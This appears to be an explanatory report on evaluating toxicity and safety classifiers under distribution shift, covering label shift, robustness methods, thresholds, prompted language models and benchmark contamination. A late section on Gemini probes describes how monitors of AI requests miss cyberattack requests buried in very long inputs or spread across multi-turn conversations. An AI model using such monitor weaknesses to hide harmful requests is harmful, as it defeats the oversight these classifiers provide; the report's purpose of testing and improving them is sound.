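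The exception is more worrying for the forum's team because it concerns toxicity. Yuan and colleagues suspect that models with higher accuracy on Civil Comments rely more on misleading cues, which AdvCivil's alterations remove. Their results for language models suggest another explanation. T0-3B, which received only instructions, got 10.6% of Civil Comments and 80.9% of AdvCivil right. LLaMA-7B, which also saw a few examples, got 89.7% and 20.2% right. If about 10% of the Civil Comments and 80% of AdvCivil were toxic, a program that called everything toxic would score almost exactly the same as T0-3B, and one that called everything harmless would score almost exactly the same as LLaMA-7B.

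Because the class frequencies are reversed between the two datasets, a model that flags fewer texts will usually gain accuracy on Civil Comments and lose it on AdvCivil, whether or not it relies on misleading cues. Label shift could therefore explain much of the negative correlation. By the same estimate, a program that never flagged anything would be more accurate on Civil Comments than the fine-tuned T5, which scored 87.2%. To find out whether better models really handle disguised insults worse, an evaluator should compare their recall and false-positive rates instead of their accuracy.

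Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a negative relationship between ID and OOD accuracy without any adversarial texts. They trained a very small BERT model to sort Wild-Time's papers by subject, using several standard methods with 10 random seeds each. After every pass through the training data, they measured accuracy on papers from the training period and on later papers, which served as the OOD data. Higher accuracy on the training period went with lower accuracy on later papers, both between methods and within the runs of a single method. Some methods correct for class frequencies, which may explain part of the difference between methods, but not the trade-off within each one.

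Developers often stop training when in-distribution accuracy peaks, but in this task they would have missed the version that worked best on later papers. The forum's team could save a few versions from different stages of training and compare them on labelled forum posts.

Sometimes the in-distribution score doesn't help predict how a model will perform on other data. Teney and colleagues cite an experiment in which BERT models that differed only in their random seeds scored about the same on MNLI but very differently on HANS, a language inference dataset designed so that a word-overlap shortcut fails.

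### A good average with a bad half

Averaging can also produce a strong line. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Civil Comments with 710 text models, from BERT to GPT-2. The out-of-distribution set had 52,823 comments, with a different mix of identity groups from the training data.

1. They recorded which comments each model classified correctly.
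2. They fixed a number of comments, such as 25,000, and searched for a subset of that size on which models with higher ID accuracy did as badly as possible relative to the others.
3. They measured the correlation on models that had played no part in the search.

The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.98 over all 52,823 comments but −0.96 on the selected 25,000. It was also 0.98 on a random 25,000 and on the 25,000 that models most often got wrong, so neither chance nor general difficulty explains the reversal.

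An invented example shows how both correlations can hold. Model A correctly classifies 80% of the selected comments and 88% of the rest, while model B correctly classifies 78% and 94%. B is more accurate overall, at 86.4% to 84.2%, but A would be the better choice for a forum whose posts resembled the selected comments.

The subset came from a search for the worst possible case, so it doesn't show that any real site receives such a mix of comments. The correlation of −0.96 also doesn't measure how many points the better models lose. And the selected comments might contain a different share of toxic ones, which could reverse the correlation, as it may have done for AdvCivil. The researchers checked this for a set of chest X-rays and found that class frequencies had hardly changed. The same check would be useful for Civil Comments. The finding still gives the forum's team a reason to compare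 models separately on insults, swearing and posts about identity groups before trusting an overall ranking.

One might hope that a model that does better on one OOD dataset than its ID score predicts is robust in general. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this for language inference. They trained OPT and OLMo2 language models on either MNLI or SNLI and tested them on seven other datasets at many points during training. For each OOD dataset, they fitted a curve f that predicts the OOD score from the ID score, and computed what was left over:

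e = OOD score − f(ID score)

They then correlated these remainders between pairs of datasets. For some pairs, the correlation was positive with one model and negative with another, and neither model size nor the choice of training set explained the differences. An unexpectedly good result on one dataset was therefore no reason to expect one on a different dataset. For example, the largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, got 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

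The models learned from at most 128 examples, and the study compared stages of the same training run. Finished classifiers trained on hundreds of thousands of comments might behave more consistently. For the forum, the study is still a good reason to test on several datasets before calling any model robust.

### What a benchmark with the line leaves untested

Researchers often take the line as evidence that misleading cues do little harm in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that it may be a fault of the benchmarks. A test can reveal that a model relies on a misleading cue only if using the cue hurts performance on the test data. They derived conditions for this and showed that the strong positive correlation disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD benchmarks they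 examined still had this correlation, so in their view these benchmarks don't test what they are supposed to.

Their audit covered mainly image datasets, but they also applied their framework to Civil Comments and found misleading correlations there, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). A likely example is the correlation between toxicity and the name of a frequently attacked group. The name can help a classifier detect toxic comments on another news site but mislead it on a forum where members of that group talk among themselves.

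The argument is convincing for benchmarks meant to detect reliance on such cues, but the same benchmarks can still be useful for forecasting. If a cue works on the forum much as it does in Civil Comments, a test in which it also works fairly represents the forum. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend prioritizing benchmarks without the line, which makes sense for comparing methods that are supposed to remove misleading cues. But a collection chosen this way would exaggerate how often ID scores are misleading, just as BOSS's choice of difficult datasets exaggerates the usual drop.

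The image evidence suggests that earlier studies overlooked some negative correlations between ID and OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues trained 1,000 classifiers in the ordinary way on tissue slides, starting from 10 pretrained models. For most of these starting points, ID accuracy rose and OOD accuracy fell as training went on. The trend disappeared when the researchers plotted all the starting points together and kept only the classifiers trained longest. They found negative correlations in four of five further datasets, including the paper-sorting task. In a set of 71,433 chest X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues found a subset of 55,000 on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse.

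Faulty training labels could have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative. Annotators disagreed on many of the texts in Civil Comments, so the team can't rule this out.

The line is more useful for discarding models than for choosing one. If one classifier is 10 points behind another on Civil Comments and on several other toxicity datasets, the team can probably drop it. If the candidates are within a point or two of each other, the team should keep them all until it can compare them on forum posts. Keeping them all matters even more when the candidates are of different kinds, since Perspective moved up the rankings on random tweets and prompted language models often overtake fine-tuned classifiers on out-of-distribution data.

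### Gains from robustness methods

Developers of training methods usually report a gain, meaning the difference between a model trained with their method and one trained in the ordinary way. A gain could survive a change of dataset even if both scores fell. To find out whether existing gains do, Yuan and colleagues compared five methods with ordinary fine-tuning across BOSS:

- EDA adds altered copies of the training texts.
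- FreeLB slightly disturbs the model's internal representation of words during training.
- Focal loss gives more weight to texts that the model finds hard.
- Label smoothing discourages the model from being completely certain.
- The ensemble method trains the model alongside a deliberately biased one, so that it learns what the biased one misses.

The table gives toxicity accuracies. It leaves out EDA, whose four scores match those of ordinary fine-tuning to two decimal places, possibly because of a copying error.

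| Method | Civil Comments (ID) | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.2 | 57.5 | 63.8 | 68.8 |
| FreeLB | 85.6 | 63.6 | 62.2 | 68.0 |
| Focal loss | 87.1 | 57.7 | 62.3 | 67.7 |
| Label smoothing | 86.7 | 57.8 | 62.7 | 68.0 |
| Ensemble | 83.0 | 47.0 | 61.1 | 65.3 |

None of the four methods beat ordinary fine-tuning on Implicit Hate or ToxiGen. FreeLB was the most effective method across the five tasks and helped on more than half the datasets. It raised the OOD average for toxicity by 1.2 points, but only because of a 6-point gain on AdvCivil. That gain is doubtful because the paper gives two different figures for the ordinary model on AdvCivil, and they differ by slightly more than the gain.

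Suppose that the gain is real and that 1 forum post in 100 contains disguised spellings. If FreeLB gained 6 points on those posts and lost 1.5 on the rest, as it did on Civil Comments, it would lower overall accuracy by about 1.4 points. The team might still accept this if it were mainly worried about members evading the filter, but the average over three OOD datasets would have made the method look like a general improvement.

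Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined whether the same method performs best on different benchmarks. They compared results for 22 methods, scored by accuracy on the worst group. The best method on one image benchmark came second to last on another. On the two text benchmarks, Civil Comments and MNLI, GroupDRO came first both times. GroupDRO trains a model to do well on its worst group.

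Instead of averaging over benchmarks, Bell and colleagues recommend relying on the one that most resembles the data at hand. They measure resemblance by how much a misleading cue adds to the difficulty of the task:

K = log [P(correct labels | re-weighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model)]

Both probabilities are for the worst group in the test data. The re-weighted model is trained with more weight on small groups, which makes the cue less useful to it. A high K means the cue causes much of the difficulty. K was 1.00 for Civil Comments and −0.15 for MNLI, so a method that works on one needn't work on the other, although GroupDRO did. To compute K for the forum, the team would need labelled posts that are also marked with the groups they mention. Toxic posts about any one group will be rare, so the team probably couldn't do this in the first year.

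### Rewriting posts before classifying them

O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, left the classifier unchanged and altered its input. A language model rewrites the new text in the style of a few examples from the training data. The classifier scores the original and several rewrites, and the system combines the results, for example by averaging the probabilities.

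With BERT as the classifier, this raised OOD accuracy by 5.12 points for sentiment, 7.18 for toxicity and 1.15 for news topics. The sentiment and toxicity datasets came from BOSS. The reported average of 4.48 points gives each task equal weight, although sentiment and toxicity had three OOD datasets each and news topics had one. Among older ways of varying the text, translating it into German and back raised accuracy by 2.85 points on average, while inserting or replacing single words slightly lowered it.

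The news test is the most informative about the cause of the errors. O'Brien and colleagues made a social-media-style version of each test article in AG News, a dataset with four topics. They kept the topics and labels the same, so any drop in performance should come from the writing style. Rewriting is designed to undo changes of style, yet it gained only 1.15 points here, the smallest gain of the three tasks. The altered articles are synthetic, so real social media posts about the news might be harder or easier to classify.

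The larger gains on BOSS are harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues call these datasets OOD because models trained on the ID data struggle with them. They didn't investigate why, so some of the texts may just be difficult ID examples. Rewriting might therefore help with texts that are hard for any model, rather than specifically with texts from unfamiliar sources. BERT's accuracy on Civil Comments itself rose by 2.99 points, which fits this explanation. Comparing the target drop with and without rewriting would help distinguish the two explanations. If the classifier is going to meet many difficult posts, the gain is useful either way, but the team shouldn't describe it as protection against a change of website.

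Rewriting is also risky for toxicity classification because the prompt allows the language model to change details if necessary. It might turn "you absolute muppet" into polite disagreement. The classifier still scores the original post, but several mild versions could outvote it. The team should read a sample of rewritten insults before using the method.

### Giving up accuracy for the worst group

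Some methods improve one result but worsen another. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained a small language model to predict the words of a comment given its label. To classify a new comment, the model computes the probability of the text under each label, toxic or harmless, and chooses the label that gives the higher probability. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which can rely on one or two indicative words, this one has to model the whole text.

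On Civil Comments, the method's accuracy on the worst group was 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for an ordinary classifier, but its overall in-distribution (ID) accuracy was only 79.8%, compared with 90.6%. The method therefore did better on the worst group than its ID accuracy would predict, which researchers call effective robustness. Effective robustness shows that a method has changed how a model generalises, but it doesn't measure how many errors users will encounter. This method would still be a poor choice for a forum that automatically hides posts if its errors were as common there.

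The gains in these studies come from benchmark datasets, not from random samples of what a deployed classifier processed. The team can test a promising method on its own posts by running the old and new classifiers on the same 1,000 posts and checking only those where they disagree. If they disagree on 60, and the new one is right on 38 and the old one on 22, accuracy rises by 1.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5. Because nearly all the posts are harmless, this comparison mostly shows whether the new method causes fewer false alarms, not whether it catches more insults.

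### Operating points

A forum that hides posts needs a threshold, and a classifier with a good overall score can fail badly at the threshold its developers chose. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, give an example from a different task, telling machine-written text from human writing. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on MAGE, a collection of texts from ten sources and 27 language models. In one experiment, they held out each source in turn, training on the other nine and testing on the one held out. They also trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another.

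They reported AUROC (another name for AUC), which here measures how well the detector ranks machine-written texts above human ones. They also reported the share of machine-written texts it catches at a threshold that flags 1% of human texts. FAID contains academic writing, IntelLabs contains reviews of scientific papers, and MIRAGE covers five subject areas.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
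|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | MAGE | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| Nine MAGE sources | The tenth (average) | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| FAID | IntelLabs | 0.949 | 83.2% |
| MIRAGE | FAID | 0.920 | 4.2% |

On the unseen MAGE sources, AUROC fell by only 0.05, but the share of machine-written texts caught fell by 21 points. The contrast is greater in the last two rows, where the AUROCs differ by 0.03 but one detector catches 83% of machine-written texts and the other 4%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use because they would flag a large share of human texts.

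These shares are also optimistic, because the evaluator needs labelled texts from the new source to find the threshold that gives 1% false positives. A developer who keeps a fixed threshold can do much worse. When Shen and colleagues pooled 5,000 human and 5,000 machine-written texts from the unseen sources, the detector gave 60.4% of the human texts a score of at least 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A teacher who treated that score as near-certain proof of machine writing would accuse most honest students. Nearly all of the detector's confident mistakes were human texts classified as machine-written, and it rarely made the opposite mistake.

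The AUROC remained high because most machine-written texts scored even higher. If human texts typically score 0.97 and machine-written ones 0.999, the detector still ranks them correctly, but any threshold below 0.97 flags both. The 60% figure is specific to these detectors, but a toxicity classifier's scores can shift in the same way, for instance if it responds to swearing that the forum allows.

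When the scores have shifted but the ranking is still good, a new threshold solves much of the problem. The forum's team can set one with posts it has already labelled:

1. After two months, it has 1,000 random posts, of which about 980 are harmless.
2. It sorts the harmless posts by the classifier's score and sets the threshold so that only the top ten exceed it.
3. The measured false-positive rate is then about 1%, and the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.9%.
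4. It counts how many of the 20 or so toxic posts exceed the threshold, which gives a rough first estimate of recall.

If the classifier flags almost no toxic posts at the threshold, it can't separate the classes well enough there, and the team needs a better model. The detector trained on MIRAGE had this problem on FAID, where it caught only 4.2% even with a threshold suited to the new data.

A few labelled texts can also improve the model itself. Shen and colleagues trained a version of their detector to adapt quickly, gave it ten human-written and ten machine-written examples from each unseen source, and combined its scores with those of the original. At a 1% false positive rate, the combination caught 69.0% of machine-written texts, up from 58.8%, and detection improved for nine of the ten sources. AUROC rose only from 0.934 to 0.947, so an evaluator who looked at AUROC alone might have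 dismissed the method.

The team should measure the false-positive rate again with each month's new labels. If the forum gets 500 posts a day and 490 are harmless, a rate of 1% means about five wrongly hidden posts a day, and a rate of 5% means about 25. The moderators would probably notice the longer queue after such a rise before they had enough new toxic posts to detect a change in recall.

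## Testing classifiers built on large language models

The forum's team could also prompt a large language model to judge whether each post breaks the rules, instead of training a classifier. For a classifier trained on Civil Comments, in-distribution data means more comments from that dataset. A prompted model has no training set for the task, but its developer has trained it on much of the public web. That training data may include Civil Comments, the social network posts and the forum, so a second dataset isn't necessarily one the model wasn't trained on. If the labels were online too, the model may have memorised some of them.

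### What counts as unfamiliar text

Outsiders can rarely check whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data, because most developers keep those data secret. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on recognising OOD input, adds that the training data are so broad that it is hard to find anything outside them, and that training in several phases makes it ambiguous what "in-distribution" refers to. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids these problems by training a small model from scratch, which a team that rents a finished model can't do. The model is trained on machine-written stories that should contain no typos, so that misspelled words are new to it.

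Yuan and colleagues concede that nobody knows which of BOSS's datasets are OOD for large language models. They are certain only of a shift in time, which requires test data released after the model's training data end. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) tests Llama 2 and Mixtral on product reviews from Flipkart and on medical cases, and states the assumption that both datasets are OOD for these models. The models' training data may not include those particular reviews, but they almost certainly include many similar ones.

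Drops in score are also hard to compare when the training distribution is unknown. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, using the same out-of-distribution photographs for both. Whichever collection supplied the in-distribution test, the models trained on the other collection seemed more robust. A model looks robust when its "in-distribution" test comes from another model's training data, because its score starts lower and so drops less.

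### A 2023 comparison

BOSS's language-model results have this problem. The table compares a T5 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews or Civil Comments with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, which received only instructions. (The T5's toxicity scores are the ones that the paper lists next to the language models.)

| Dataset | Fine-tuned T5 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (T5's training source) | 90.9 | 85.6 |
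| DynaSent | 47.4 | 74.5 |
| SemEval | 49.9 | 68.3 |
| SST | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Civil Comments (T5's training source) | 88.6 | 76.1 |
| AdvCivil | 50.7 | 80.6 |
| Implicit Hate | 62.3 | 52.7 |
| ToxiGen | 65.7 | 72.8 |

Yuan and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned models do better on in-distribution data and large language models do better on most out-of-distribution data. From Amazon to DynaSent, the T5 model fine-tuned on Amazon lost 44 points and gpt-3.5-turbo lost 11. But gpt-3.5-turbo was not fine-tuned on Amazon, so its 11-point drop reflects only how much harder DynaSent is for it than Amazon.

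Yuan and colleagues chose the datasets partly because the T5 scored low on them, which also favoured gpt-3.5-turbo. Results on easier datasets such as Yelp might be quite different.

When the prompt included labelled examples from Amazon, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 77.2 on DynaSent. With examples from DynaSent itself, it scored 79.1. The source of the examples made even less difference on SemEval and SST. The examples in a prompt therefore don't determine what is familiar to a model the way a training set does.

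### Prompting and fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

Newer models have narrowed the gap on data from the fine-tuned classifier's own source, but they haven't closed it. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, took 46 English test sets from recent papers and replaced each paper's model with Jev, a "typed decision model" that returns a probability for each answer the user allows instead of writing text. Without any labelled examples, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of the 46: all 8 where the original method had not learned from the paper's labels, but only 4 of the 38 where it had. Three competing models, including one from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, had broadly similar results.

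Jev's most common problem was a labelling rule that the label's name doesn't reveal. In a version of Implicit Hate that sorts posts by type, annotators also used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups. Jev applied the label according to its literal meaning and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150. Šuppa and Kopčan blamed unstated rules for 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, since adding sentences that state such rules raised scores by only 2.5 points on average. A search for better questions, using 500 labelled training examples and a validation set, raised scores far more. On Implicit Hate, it raised Jev's score from 41.9 to 61.2, slightly above the original method's 60.0.

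Other studies suggest that the type of label matters. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned one on sentiment, but most did worse on topic and genre, where the labels follow specific guidelines. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) found that small fine-tuned models beat far larger prompted ones at a political science task. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that fine-tuned models cost a tenth to a hundredth as much to run.

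In most of these comparisons, however, the fine-tuned model was trained on data from the same dataset as the test, an advantage that a Civil Comments classifier wouldn't have on the forum. *From Specialization to Generalization* is closer to the team's situation. It tuned a language model on several hate speech datasets and tested it on one left out of training, which generally worked better than prompting alone. On AMI18, a dataset about misogyny, the score was 59.8 with prompting, 78.4 after tuning on the other datasets and 81.0 when AMI18's own training data were included. Labels from other datasets can evidently help a language model too, although on HateDay's random tweets prompted models did no better overall than existing classifiers.

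The number of labels the team would need to train a classifier that outperforms Jev depends on the data. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) found that a fine-tuned DeBERTa overtook Jev on HateXplain after 100 to 250 labels. It needed 2,500 to 5,000 on one dataset of requests to a digital assistant, and never clearly overtook Jev on another. The forum would probably need more labels than HateXplain did, because HateXplain's classes are fairly balanced. With 2% toxic posts, a random sample of 250 posts would contain about five toxic ones.

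Iqbal and colleagues also simulated 2,000 changes in class frequencies. A fine-tuned classifier learns how common each class was in its training data, while a prompted model hasn't learned this for the task, though it may still favour some labels. On average, the changes in frequency reduced the reliability of Jev's probabilities by at most one point more than DeBERTa's. The larger problem was that even before these changes, Jev's stated confidence on HateXplain differed from its actual accuracy by about 28 points on average. The team therefore shouldn't hide posts just because a model's stated confidence is 90%. It should set the threshold using labelled forum posts, as it would for any other classifier.

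### Checking whether the model has seen the test

Contamination, the presence of test data in a model's training data, usually raises scores, so it matters most when a prompted model wins. Jev's many losses to fine-tuned methods would still be valid even if it had been trained on some of the test sets. Its 12 successes are less certain because Šuppa and Kopčan didn't test for contamination.

Evaluators have four main defences. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination by which of these defences it gets past.

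A model can't have memorised test items that nobody has published, but it may still know the material they came from. For example, a private set of medical questions written from published case reports may test recall of those reports. Private data can also leak during testing. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) cites a warning that developers collect training data from calls to their own services. Šuppa and Kopčan therefore sent their texts to Jev through a service that stores nothing, but OpenAI could keep the texts it received for up to 30 days.

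A model can't have been trained on posts written after its training cut-off, which is why Yuan and colleagues trusted only a shift in time. New posts may still closely resemble old ones. An insult from November 2026, for example, may differ from one in the training data by a single name. If the score falls on new posts, the evaluator can't tell whether the model had memorised the old ones or the language has changed. The protection also lasts only until the next version of the model, which will have a later cut-off. Models that can search the web need a further precaution, since they might find the answers during the test.

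**Contamination tests.** The oldest method is to search for long runs of words that occur in both the test and the training data. *WinoWhat* (2025) points out that this requires access to the training data and misses rephrased items. The overlap can be large. One public web collection contains 58.2% of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known reasoning test.

Other methods need only the model's output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests base models, which have learned only to continue text. It prompts a model with a few solved examples and a test question, then lets it keep writing. If the model produces other questions from the same test, word for word and with their answers, it has very probably trained on them. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none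 of OpenBookQA. When the researchers counted every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of four models. That correction is harsh, because ERNIE could have solved some of those items without having trained on them.

None of the 20 benchmarks concerns sentiment or toxicity, and the method would be harder to apply to those tasks. Reproducing a Civil Comment proves that the model was trained on the text, but with only two possible labels, adding the right one is little evidence that it was trained on the label too. A negative result is also weak evidence, since a model may have memorized an item without reproducing it. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the developers of an earlier test didn't know how much of the data their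 target models had been trained on, so they couldn't tell how well the test detects contamination.

To check whether a model has memorised a multiple-choice test, evaluators can hide part of an item and ask the model to restore it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which restored the hidden part far less often in newly generated questions than in older benchmarks. They still restored some of the new questions, probably because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess does not prove memorisation.

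An evaluator can check for memorisation by rewording old test items and comparing the scores. A model that has memorised the originals should do worse on the new versions, provided that these are equally difficult and keep their labels. Both conditions are hard to meet for toxicity because a paraphrase can easily soften an insult. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that one safety classifier scored 57 points lower on newly written prompts than on public ones, but the new prompts were also subtler, so memorisation may explain only part of the gap.

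The forum's team can easily combine two of these defences. Although its posts are public, it can keep the moderators' labels private and test on posts written after the model's cut-off. It would have to repeat the test with newer posts whenever it adopts a newer model. For comparisons on Civil Comments or AdvCivil, the accurate entry under contamination is usually "unknown", which Angulo and colleagues allow in their reporting form.

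### From social media to chatbot prompts

Companies also use text classifiers to screen what people write to chatbots. Early tools for this came from social media, and Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how well they worked on chatbot messages in *ToxicChat*. They randomly sampled opening messages from the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. After cleaning, 10,166 messages remained, of which 7.1% were toxic. Social media users mostly state their views, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a toxic message to a chatbot may look like a polite request.

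Perspective caught 2.7% of the toxic messages at its recommended threshold of 0.7, and OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7%. Lin and colleagues then trained the same small model, RoBERTa, on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's online comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 |
| ToxiGen | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse aimed at chatbots) | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
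| Six older datasets combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |

The last row shows a reference model. Measured against it, the target drop for Jigsaw's comments is about 44 points, so difficult messages alone don't explain the low score. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because only the reference model was trained on labels from the ToxicChat annotators. Training on ConvAbuse, the dataset closest to the deployment, worked better than training on all six datasets together, though its results varied widely between runs.

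Perspective's 2.7% is partly due to the choice of threshold. To save work, Lin and colleagues treated every message that Perspective scored below about 0.04 as harmless. In a trial, only 1 of 48 toxic messages scored below that. Nearly all toxic messages therefore scored between 0.04 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.04 would catch almost all of them, but it would also flag about 39% of all messages, and fewer than one in five of the flagged messages would be toxic. Perspective's scores were somewhat informative, but no threshold would have made it a good filter.

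Later benchmarks don't always keep what made ToxicChat representative. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) pools 4,984 ToxicChat texts with eight other sources, relabels them and balances safe and unsafe texts, so a classifier's precision will look higher than it would at ToxicChat's original prevalence. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) draws its main test sets from a company's real traffic, but it builds a separate set for each of six new threats and adds harmless examples where the traffic contained too few. These sets can show whether a classifier recognises a new threat, but not how many false alarms it would cause per day.

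Safety classifiers built for chatbots and AI agents also perform better on some kinds of text than others. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 of them in eight domains and found that each had its own strengths, with LLM Guard doing especially well on social media. Performance was more consistent within a domain. In *UniGuard* (2026), one classifier did well at checking texts against a written policy but failed on records of AI agents' actions, while another was best on those records but weaker at the policy checks. Sets of harmful prompts may also differ greatly from ordinary chat traffic, as Kaur's comparison showed, so a team should test a safety classifier on the type of input it will receive.

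### Longer inputs and longer conversations

The length of the input can matter as much as its source. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's use of probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations while it processes a request. This takes far less computation than having a second language model read everything.

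They trained most of their probes on inputs under 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and tested them on long inputs, mostly code. The long inputs in the harmless set averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 |
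| Attention probe (weighted average) | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| The same, trained on long inputs too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 |
| Probe using the highest single tokens | 9.5 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 82.1 |
| Probe using the highest 10-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 |

An example explains the first row. Suppose each of 100 harmful tokens scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags an input whose average score is above 0. If the input has 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.1 and the probe flags it. If the input has 900,000 tokens, the average is almost −1 and the probe misses the same harmful passage.

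Taking the highest score avoids this but causes more false alarms on long inputs. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, an input of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm about once in a thousand times. With 900,000 tokens, the chance of a false alarm is about 59% if the tokens are independent. The probe in the fourth row caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. Averaging within short windows and then taking the highest window average kept both error rates low. Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

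The chosen probe, in the fifth row, missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 9% of short attacks, even though its training data had included such longer conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 13.5% of the longer attacks, but it flagged 12 of 61 harmless conversations about security (19.7%), while the probe flagged 7 (11.5%). That difference in false alarms could easily be chance.

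Both shifts are artificial. Kramár and colleagues made the long inputs by adding public code to short requests, and a language model wrote the conversations. Real long inputs may hide a request less neatly or spread it over many files. The long attacks also used different requests from the short ones, so length wasn't the only difference. Still, the rise in missed attacks from 10% to 88% is hard to explain without the change in length.

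The forum's team can use the same design on a small scale. It can take 100 insults that its classifier catches, paste each into the beginning, middle or end of a long harmless post, and count how many the classifier still catches. It should also run the same posts without the insults, to check whether the classifier is flagging every long post. For insults that depend on an earlier reply, it can score the same post with and without the preceding messages.
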